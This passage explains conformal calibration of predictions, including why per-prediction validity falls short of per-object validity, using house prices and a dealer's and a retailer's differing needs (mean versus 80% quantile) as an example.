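Each candidate label gives a slightly different corrected prediction, and both guarantees apply to the one computed with the true label, which is unknown in advance. This matters mainly for small samples, because the candidates' predictions converge quickly as the calibration set grows. Even with a large sample, validity for each prediction does not guarantee validity for each object. If the model predicts 300 thousand for both a terraced house and a villa, they get the same interval. A calibrated mean is enough for the dealer, whose expected profit depends only on the mean price, but the retailer needs the 80% quantile.
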